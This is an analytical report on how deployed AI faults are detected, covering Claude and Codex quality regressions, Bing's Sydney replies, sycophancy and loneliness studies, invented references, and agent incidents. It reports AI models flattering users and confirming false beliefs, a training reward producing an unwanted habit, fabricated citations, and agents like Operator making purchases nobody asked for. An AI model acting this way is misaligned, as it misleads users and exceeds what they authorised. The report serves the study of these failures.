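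Microsoft may have been warned about Bing's faults before the launch. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that on 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had replied with those words. The support representative who answered apparently had no idea what was going on. Mollman could not verify the exchange, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing and that it had begun testing the feature in India in late 2020. The company's chief technology officer later said that faults like Bing's would be "impossible to discover in the lab", but if the forum post was genuine, a user had already found one outside the lab and reported it. Microsoft limited the chats ten days after the launch, which was 86 days after that complaint.

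## Does wide deployment reveal AI errors sooner?

AI companies often argue that releasing a model is the best way to find its faults, because millions of users will try things that no tester thought of. The evidence mostly supports this for faults that one user can see in one answer. It is much weaker for faults that appear only when someone compares many answers, and there is hardly any evidence yet on harms that take months to develop.

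### The argument for learning from use

OpenAI follows a policy it calls iterative deployment, releasing a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and learning from how people use them. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump, so it treated early systems with great caution and at first withheld GPT-2. It now expects gradual progress, and on this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI's newer *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) adds that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so companies should combine tests before release with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

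A company that hosts a chatbot has advantages over a drug maker in finding and correcting errors. It can keep a record of every answer, whereas a drug maker never sees patients take their pills. It can compare two versions in an A/B test, and it can replace a faulty version for everyone. A system that makes millions of decisions a day can also gather in minutes the evidence that a small one needs years to collect.

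Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argues that the policy tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That would matter little for a chatbot that insults people, because the evidence would appear within a day. But if a harm takes a year to appear, the evidence would come too late. The policy also relies on each model resembling the one before it, but OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

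The main example in OpenAI's 2026 statement comes from limited use inside the company. OpenAI noticed behaviour that its tests had missed, paused access, and wrote new tests before restoring access. This is good evidence for watching a small release closely, but it doesn't show that a wide release would have revealed the problem sooner.

### Three faults in Claude

In early August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the systems that run the models. The first sent some requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. The second occasionally gave very unlikely words a high probability, so a few Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third appeared when a change Anthropic had made to improve how Claude chooses its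 next word exposed an older flaw, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes dropped the most probable one.

| Fault | Onset | Share of requests | Fix | Days from onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% for the model Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | Began on 4 September; complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September | 30 to first fix, 42 to completion |
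| Stray characters | 25 August | Not published | Rollback on 2 September | 8 |
| Lost best word | 25 or 26 August | Not published | Rollback for the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September | 9–10 and 17–18 |

The complaints began at about the same time as the first fault, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but engineers didn't immediately connect them with the change. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic said in a public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. Willison (2025) notes that an earlier problem with two Opus models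 lasted only 56.5 hours.

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model, and gives changes to a small group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its final score may hardly change, and partly because the scores varied too much by chance. User reports were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. The first fault also tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so some people had a very bad experience while others noticed nothing. With the third fault, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

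Anthropic's privacy rules also made its logs less useful. The rules limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects people who discuss their health or their employer's secrets, but it kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

An average over all requests can make a serious fault look tiny. Suppose 5% of ordinary answers are bad, but 15% of those from the wrong servers are (both rates are invented). By the earlier formula for detecting an error, about 40 answers from the wrong servers would reveal the difference. If 0.8% of all requests go to those servers, the overall share of bad answers rises only from 5% to 5.08%, and engineers would need about 640,000 answers to detect the rise. A large company collects that many quickly, but a busy Monday or a new group of users could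 easily move the average by 0.08 points. Engineers would do better to compare answers by server, but someone has to suspect the servers first, unless a system makes such comparisons routinely. Anthropic has since promised to test its production systems continuously.

The fix also took longer than would be expected if Anthropic only had to replace one central model. The company began correcting the routing on 4 September, but the correction took 12 days to reach all of its own platform and two more to reach Amazon's cloud service.

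### More faults that averages missed

Something very similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that the company had meant as improvements:

- On 4 March it reduced how long the model thinks by default, because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this after 34 days.
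- On 26 March it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, to make them faster and cheaper to resume. By mistake the program then kept clearing it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. Anthropic fixed this after 15 days.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its messages short, which hurt the quality of its code. It reversed this after four days.

The last change closely resembles the dosing case, where shorter answers also left out something that mattered. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

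Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Many employees used a different version of the program, and two unrelated experiments made the forgetfulness harder to reproduce. The company says users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible. Fortune (2026) quotes users who complained at the time that Anthropic had "gaslit" them by acting as if nothing was wrong. These complaints had real causes, though a company can't treat every complaint as proof of a fault, since some people complain after any release.

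OpenAI had investigated its own coding agent, Codex, after similar complaints the previous autumn. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that neither the team's own use nor its main product statistics showed an obvious decline. The team changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware involved, and was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. It found several small faults but no single large one. One of them, a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

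The investigation missed at least one fault, according to Fitch, the developer who found it. His *Ghost in the Codex Machine* explains that a security measure in a release of 1 October 2025 removed settings that some users' programs needed to find fast maths libraries. The programs still ran, but at least 11 times more slowly in the cases he describes, and without an obvious error message. Fitch reported the fault on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release. He could reproduce the fault on his own computer and trace it to one change in the code's history, but most people who get a bad answer from a chatbot can't examine the system that produced it.

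Sometimes the problem is a pattern across many answers, none of which anyone would call an error on its own. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors. One such metaphor may be charming, but use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI counted the word because a safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and asked colleagues to include it in a check.

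OpenAI wasn't alarmed until mentions of goblins increased further with GPT-5.4. It then found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI's reward signal for encouraging this personality had also favoured creature words, and the habit had spread to answers that didn't use the personality. Training had rewarded the fault, as it had with the thumbs-up ratings behind the GPT-4o update. Counting words revealed the problem because the count was separate from the reward.

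OpenAI retired the personality and removed the reward in March 2026, about four months after it first measured the habit. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. Replacing the earlier model therefore wouldn't remove the error, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress it.

### What conversation logs can show

AI models can read millions of conversations, which no team of people could do. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, in which a model notes details of each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Software then groups similar notes, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. In ordinary research, analysts see only the groups. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested the tool on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. It recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Analysing 100,000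 conversations cost about $49, so price is no longer much of an obstacle.

Clio uncovered a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's safety filters, which wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. These false alarms are well-meant errors, since the filters were supposed to protect people. Tamkin and colleagues found them by having a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then looking for groups that the filters flagged often but the model rated as harmless. Such a disagreement shows that the filter is wrong only if the model's ratings are right, which the researchers assumed after testing how reliable the ratings were.

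Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove a problem is absent, isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, and covers only the conversation itself. In the dosing case, it might list "medicine doses for children" as a topic, but it probably wouldn't reveal the missing limit unless an analyst thought to check whether each answer included one. Anthropic has since built a tool that interviews people about what they do with Claude's answers, but a parent who doesn't know the sixth dose was a mistake can't report it as one.

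Privacy protections make rare errors harder to find. Tools of this kind drop groups with too few conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how attackers might extract private information from these tools, gives a minimum of 50 as an example. With that minimum, a pattern in a sample of 250,000 conversations is dropped unless it appears in at least one in 5,000. Anthropic doesn't apply its minimum in its own safety investigations, so the restriction mostly affects research, including work by outsiders.

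Outsiders have seldom had access to such data. In 2026 Anthropic let teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. Each team chose its own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations, but no raw text. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says that the teams could publish findings inconvenient for the company. The samples left out business customers, so they reveal little about employers or insurers that use AI on other people. Anthropic also plans to substantially raise the minimum size for a group of conversations, after privacy testers linked one group to a popular open-source project. This should protect users better, but it should also hide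 more of the rare errors.

According to the appendix, researchers will also overstate the harm if they ask the model to name a fault in every conversation, because it will find one even where Claude behaved well. METR's sample covered the weeks before and after a new model's release, which can show whether something changed but not whether the new model caused it, since people may also have brought different tasks to that model. Random assignment would separate the two explanations.

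Log analysis is hardest when the user may already have been ill. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had put the number of weekly users at 800 million. At that scale, the group with possible psychosis or mania would be about 560,000 people, and each of the other two would be about 1.2 million.

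Such rare signs are hard to count. Among a million users, 0.07% is 700 people. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would find 630 cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and says its estimates may change materially.

Even perfect counts wouldn't show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill, because people who already have psychosis or suicidal thoughts also use chatbots. To test whether it had, researchers could give different versions to random groups and follow the users' health, or at least compare users with similar non-users. OpenAI has compared the answers that different versions give. In difficult conversations about severe symptoms, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. This is decent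 evidence that the answers improved by OpenAI's standards, but it doesn't show how the users fared.

On a new test of such conversations, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 92% of the time, while the August version met it only 27% of the time. OpenAI chose examples that were likely to cause failures, so ordinary conversations would have gone much better. Still, the August version was already in use before OpenAI published these results.

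Logs help even less with open-weight models, because developers normally don't receive the conversations when people run a downloaded model on their own computers. Developers also can't recall these models.

### A fairer comparison with medicine

Comparing three days for a chatbot with 4.2 years for a drug is misleading, because the chatbot cases were famous for faults anyone could see. A fairer comparison separates errors by how people discover them.

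| When the error can be seen | AI systems | Medicine and government |
|---|---|---|
| At once, by one user | Median of about three days to first action in seven famous cases; about six months before New York acknowledged MyCity's faults | Robodebt: almost three years from wide press coverage to the end of the practice |
| Only across many cases | Claude's routing fault: 30 days to first fix; Codex fault found by Fitch: 100 days | Johnson & Johnson vaccine: 45 days to the pause; rofecoxib: about five years to withdrawal |
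| Only after months or years | No completed case with reliable dates | No separate figure; the drug medians mix slow harms with quick ones |

When errors are visible at once, how long they last seems to depend mainly on whether the people in charge want to know about them. Robodebt's victims could recognise a false debt as easily as a chatbot's users recognise a false answer. The errors of MyCity, an AI system run by a government, lasted far longer than those of the commercial chatbots.

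The vaccine case suggests that medicine can notice errors that appear only across many cases about as quickly as an AI company can, at least when the harm is distinctive and someone is watching for it. Six unusual blood clots stood out, whereas heart attacks in patients taking rofecoxib had many other possible explanations. An AI company needs less proof before it acts. Anthropic reversed its word-choice change for Sonnet 4 although it could not reproduce the fault there, and users lost little. A regulator who withdraws a drug on a suspicion may take it away from patients it helps. Being able to act on weak evidence is an advantage for AI companies, but it doesn't show that they notice problems sooner.

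The AI figures in the middle row are probably too favourable. They come from faults that somebody found and wrote about, and the users were often programmers, who notice when code fails. Without such users, an automated error can last for years, as the bias in the hospital software did.

It is too early to make this comparison for slow harms. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so as of October 2026 it can't have a recorded delay as long as the 4.2-year median for new drugs. A study like Downing's on today's chatbots would find short delays partly because slow harms have not had time to appear, and adding users doesn't make a harm develop faster.

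### When more users help

More users speed up discovery only if the error leaves a sign that someone can recognise and report, or that the company already records. Users can easily notice Thai characters in an English answer, but a child's liver test helps reveal an error only if somebody links it to the conversation. The company also has to compare affected answers with unaffected ones from the same period, or a fault in 0.8% of requests will look like ordinary variation. The measure used to detect errors has to be separate from whatever training rewarded. Someone with the power to change the system also has to take the result seriously before complaints become overwhelming.

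The dosing case meets few of these conditions. Tired parents would probably rate the shorter answers highly, and the sick children would appear in hospital records that the company doesn't have. Checking the answers themselves takes very little data. If one in 20 omits the daily limit, a pharmacist who reads a random 100 has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one omission, whether the company serves ten thousand parents or ten million.

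## Which harms stay hidden despite hundreds of millions of users?

A pharmacist can find a missing dose limit by reading a hundred answers because the drug label shows what each answer should contain. There is no such reference for how often a chatbot should side with its user in a quarrel, or for how lonely people would be if they had never used one. Reading more answers won't reveal such harms, and having more users may not either. An error can escape notice because the person it harms likes the result, because the harm comes late, because each person bears too little of it to notice, or because everyone got the same version of the chatbot and there is no one to compare them with.

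### Flattery that people rate highly

Many users liked the flattery of the GPT-4o update, but the episode didn't show how much it hurt them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both flattery and its effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. When giving advice, the 11 AI models they tested endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often, on average, than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. The vote had gone against the writer every time, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

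The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being in such a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

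| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies in a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined conflict, replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". People who believe they got impartial advice have no reason to complain about it. The person who loses most may be the friend who never gets an apology and has no way to rate the chatbot's reply.

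The live chat was the most realistic of the three experiments and produced the smallest effects. All three measured intentions straight after the advice, so they don't show how many friendships suffered. They also compared flattery with criticism, and some of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than one with the neutral chatbot. This is evidence against the idea that flattery is worse than impartiality, at least after a single chat. But Cheng and colleagues had left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies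 as agreement. If Ibrahim's participants did the same, the two chatbots may have had much the same effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues did find a difference over time in a study of 1,364 people, who either discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks or used none. Those who used a flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with other people. In a separate test, 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without being told which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one.

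Experiments like these use chatbots set up by researchers. For ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using Anthropic's Clio tool. The study looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a person ends up with false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In 0.048%, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. In another 0.018%, there were signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, for example to a partner.

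The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user had already adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs that the user had acted against their own values scored far below average, probably because these signs often included regret. Users therefore seem to give low ratings once they recognise harm, but a person with a false belief doesn't know that it is false.

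These figures are rough because AI models did the classifying and users who rate conversations may be unusual. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation separately, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a message the following week and didn't tell Claude. The ratings also don't show that people would have disliked a more careful answer to the same question.

As with the GPT-4o update, collecting more of these ratings wouldn't reveal the harm. Training on them could reinforce it, but wouldn't necessarily do so. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the type used to score replies during training and found that it neither clearly favoured nor clearly discouraged disempowering replies.

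### Loneliness and lost skill

Some harms take longer to develop than most studies last. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. By the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels.

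The researchers did not assign how long each person chatted, however, so people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. Loneliness fell slightly overall, as did socialising. Fang and colleagues point out that they had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. The study therefore does not support claims that ChatGPT makes people lonely or that it comforts them.

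Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, for about a year. It links lasting companionship with a chatbot to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second. The researchers applied a statistical correction, but no correction can fully replace the missing answers. Some people may have stopped responding because they were unhappy, and others because they were busy with new friends.

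A loss of skill can also develop slowly, and the tool that causes it may hide it. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools can highlight possible growths on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined how well 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the tool once they were used to it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, based on 1,443 procedures).

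That would mean 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 unassisted examinations. But the study only compared two periods, and the patients may have differed between them. If doctors tended to use the AI tool for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, for example, the unassisted rate would have fallen without any loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's odds ratio of 0.69 lies outside that range, so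 the trial gives some evidence against a loss that large. However, the two studies measured different things, and doctors who have become less attentive might still spot the larger growths. The seven less experienced doctors found such growths more often with AI and returned roughly to their starting level afterwards, but three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The evidence for lost skill is therefore weak at present. Colonoscopy is still a useful example of how such a loss could stay hidden. A hospital that always uses the tool sees only what doctor and tool find together, which may look better than ever while the doctor gets worse. The loss would appear only when the tool was off, and a growth that the doctor then missed might take years to become a cancer. (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who oversee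 AI agents lose skill in a similar way.)

### Invented references

A false reference in a report does little harm to any one reader, who may waste ten minutes looking for a book that doesn't exist or trust a claim slightly more than it deserves. Language models can produce false references that look normal, with a plausible title and a real author, and these enter documents that people keep for decades.

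In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the automated penalties the department used against people on benefits. The report cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague whose field he knew. It also included an invented quotation from a judgment in one of the Robodebt cases. In October the department published a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations still stood.

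Neither Deloitte's checks nor the department's caught the problem before publication. Rudge noticed it because he happened to know the subject well enough to find a title absurd. In a made-up example, a report has 50 references, two of them invented, and ten readers each look up one at random. The chance that at least one reader picks an invented reference is about a third, and that reader may well assume it is a typing error.

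Courts are better at catching invented references because the other side in a dispute has a reason to look up every case. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of court cases involving material invented by AI, had listed more than 500 by the end of 2025. The database includes only inventions that somebody caught, so the count doesn't measure how common they are. Most reports and research papers have no opponent paid to check them, so a low count for them would be weak evidence that they contain few inventions.

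The correction delay is also hard to end because replacing a model that produces fake references does not correct the documents that people have already filed, copied or cited. Someone has to correct each document separately, and the harm from any one of them is rarely large enough to justify the effort.

### When everyone gets the same version

Suppose a company makes its chatbot warmer for all its users on the same day, and surveys a year later find that people are lonelier. It would be hard to tell whether the chatbot was responsible, because rents, jobs and the weather have changed too. Nobody is left on the old version for comparison, and people who don't use chatbots may have been less lonely to begin with. Researchers would also have had no comparison if every family had followed the advice on babies' sleeping position.

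A staged release gives the company a proper comparison for a few days or weeks, until the remaining users get the new version. A long-term holdout group would preserve the comparison. The company keeps a small random share of users on the old version for perhaps a year and measures the same outcomes in both groups. It has to count people in the group they started in, even if they later stop using the product, because otherwise a version that drives unhappy users away would seem to make people happier.

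The sample size needed depends on the harm. The company would need to survey about 1,700 people in each group to detect a difference in loneliness of a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual spread between people), with the same error rates as in the earlier formula. If only 37% answered after a year, as in the Character.AI study, it would have to start with about 4,600 in each group, which is a trivial number for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

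Rare harms are harder to detect. Suppose one user in 10,000 develops a serious illness in a year, and the new version raises this risk by a tenth. To detect the increase, the company would have to keep about 8.6 million people, or roughly 1% of 800 million, on the old version. If the new version is harmful, the other 99% suffer about 7,900 extra cases in that year. If it instead lowers the risk by a tenth, the people held back suffer about 86 cases that the new version would have prevented. The possible harm to the people held back is therefore small compared with the possible harm to everyone else. But the company would also need to know who fell ill, which normally means asking users for permission to see their health records.

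A holdout also requires the company to keep an old model running and secure for a year. The users kept on it may notice that their friends have something better and move to a competitor. A holdout is also hard to defend if the old version has a known fault. The company should not keep parents on an assistant that leaves out the dose limit just to preserve a control group. It could apply urgent safety fixes to both versions, but it would then learn nothing about their effects.

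A holdout compares two versions, so it can't show what life would be like without chatbots. Researchers can study that by paying people to stop using them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. The effect was larger in people with older ChatGPT accounts. This would fit a harm that builds up slowly, although long-standing users may differ in other ways.

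The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment, at 0.16 standard deviations, but by then about a quarter of the two-week group and a third of the one-day group had dropped out. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who expect a break from technology to help them may report that it did. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. The participants' friends could still use AI, so if chatbots make people less inclined to call one another, one person abstaining for two weeks won't undo that.

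### Small, unproven or outweighed

One could reply that these harms are too small to justify so much worry. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or on well-being more broadly. The 0.19-point difference in Ibrahim's study is too small for anyone to notice in their own life. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of false beliefs in fewer than 0.1% of the conversations they analysed.

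A small average effect can still matter when it reaches enough people. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and we call the loneliest 5% severely lonely. If everyone became lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, about 6.1% would be above the same threshold. Among 800 million users, that would be about nine million more severely lonely people. This is only an illustration. Zhao's participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so the effect on occasional users may be smaller or absent, and nobody knows whether the effect is the same for lonely and sociable people.

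Benefits can also outweigh a hidden harm. According to the review *Colorectal Cancer*, a 2025 analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20% in relative terms and cut the rate of missed adenomas by 55%. This is much stronger evidence than the single before-and-after Polish study of lost skill. A hospital that always has the tool available would be wrong to give it up because of that study, though it could check for lost skill by having its doctors do some examinations without AI. The case for flattery is weaker, because much of its apparent benefit is the same good ratings that hide the harm.

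It is fair to call lost skill an unproven harm, and partly fair to say the same of loneliness. The randomised experiments give good evidence that flattery affects people's judgement, but not that it does lasting damage. If we treated missing evidence as a sign that a harm was well hidden, we could never discover that a product was safe. The Norwegian doctors might have got worse, but Pedersen and colleagues did not detect a decline.

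Benefits can be just as hard to establish. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancers or deaths, since many of the extra adenomas it finds are tiny. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who chatted daily with a companion chatbot for a week felt less lonely after each chat. But loneliness also fell in the control group, so without that group the researchers would have overestimated the chatbot's effect.

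## What changes when an AI agent acts before anyone can step in?

A small rise in loneliness can go unnoticed for years, but a company that loses its customer database finds out within minutes, when the harm may already be complete. An AI agent can take a harmful step itself, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does damage only if somebody acts on it, and that person may doubt the answer, check it or ignore it.

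*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a low-stakes example. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen through a delivery service and charged about $31 to his card. If Operator had been able only to report prices, the journalist would have received a list and could have closed the window.

### How much an agent does between two checks

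Wang and colleagues argue that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how much an agent does between points of human involvement, as well as on how good the model is. Whoever sets up the agent decides how much it does between those points. They can set the same model to pause for approval before every purchase, or to run for an hour and report at the end.

Suppose an agent takes r actions a minute, a person checks its work every T minutes, and stopping it takes S minutes once that person sees a problem. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks, the agent completes roughly r(T/2 + S) more actions on average before it stops. With 20 actions a minute, a check every ten minutes and two minutes to stop the agent, that is 140 actions. Checking every two minutes cuts the number to 60. Even constant watching can't get it below 40, because the agent keeps acting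 during the two minutes it takes to stop it.

The formula counts actions, but a single action can do all the damage. The timing of human review also matters, because a person who approves the plan before the agent starts can prevent a bad step, but can only find out about it by reading a summary afterwards.

### What 695 reported incidents contain

Wang and colleagues took their cases from two public collections of reported AI failures, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for incidents involving 98 agent products, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the original news reports. They kept 695 and dropped 255, just over half of them because the system wasn't an agent in use.

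The agent's autonomy at the moment of failure was low in 453 incidents, where a person directed the work or was involved in each of the agent's contributions. It was high in 242, where the agent made and carried out decisions itself while people only delegated, approved or watched. Two researchers independently classified 139 of the incidents and agreed almost completely on the level of autonomy (Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

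The researchers also worked out 12 kinds of failure from the cases. An incident could belong to several kinds at once. The most common, with 261 incidents, was an agent going beyond what the user had asked, as with the eggs. Four kinds concern what happens after something has gone wrong:

| Failure | All incidents | Low autonomy (of 453) | High autonomy (of 242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects | 152 | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
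| The error was visible, but there was no time to intervene | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and failed | 42 | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| The people affected could not undo or remedy the harm | 42 | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe what people reported, not how often failures occur, and they draw no conclusions from differences between the counts. The percentages have the same limitation. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so the table can't show that autonomous agents fail more often than supervised ones.

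Part of what looks like the clearest result, in the second row, follows from the definitions. At low autonomy, a person is present for each contribution and so normally has a chance to object. In one of the six exceptions, Apple's AI software sent a notification that a darts player had won a championship whose final had not yet been played. The summary reached people's phones in the same step that produced it, so no one could object first.

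The first row could also be misleading. Undetected errors make up a smaller share of the high-autonomy cases, but journalists can't report errors that nobody finds, and errors in an agent's intermediate steps may be harder to find than invented references in a published report. People did find one such error, a faulty access check that the coding tool Lovable built into more than 170 apps. The high-autonomy cases also come mostly from recent years, so they involve newer products as well as more independent ones. And the collection covers more than well-meant errors, because it includes cases in which an attacker tricked an agent.

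The researchers checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over and found 23 incidents that belonged in the study, which suggests the search missed about 230 overall. All 23 fitted the existing 12 categories, so the categories seem more reliable than the counts.

All 12 kinds of failure appeared at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that giving an agent less freedom changes the form a failure takes but doesn't remove it. They admit that the result partly reflects how they built the categories, since about two-thirds of the cases they used were at low autonomy. The change in form is easier to see in individual cases.

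### The PocketOS database

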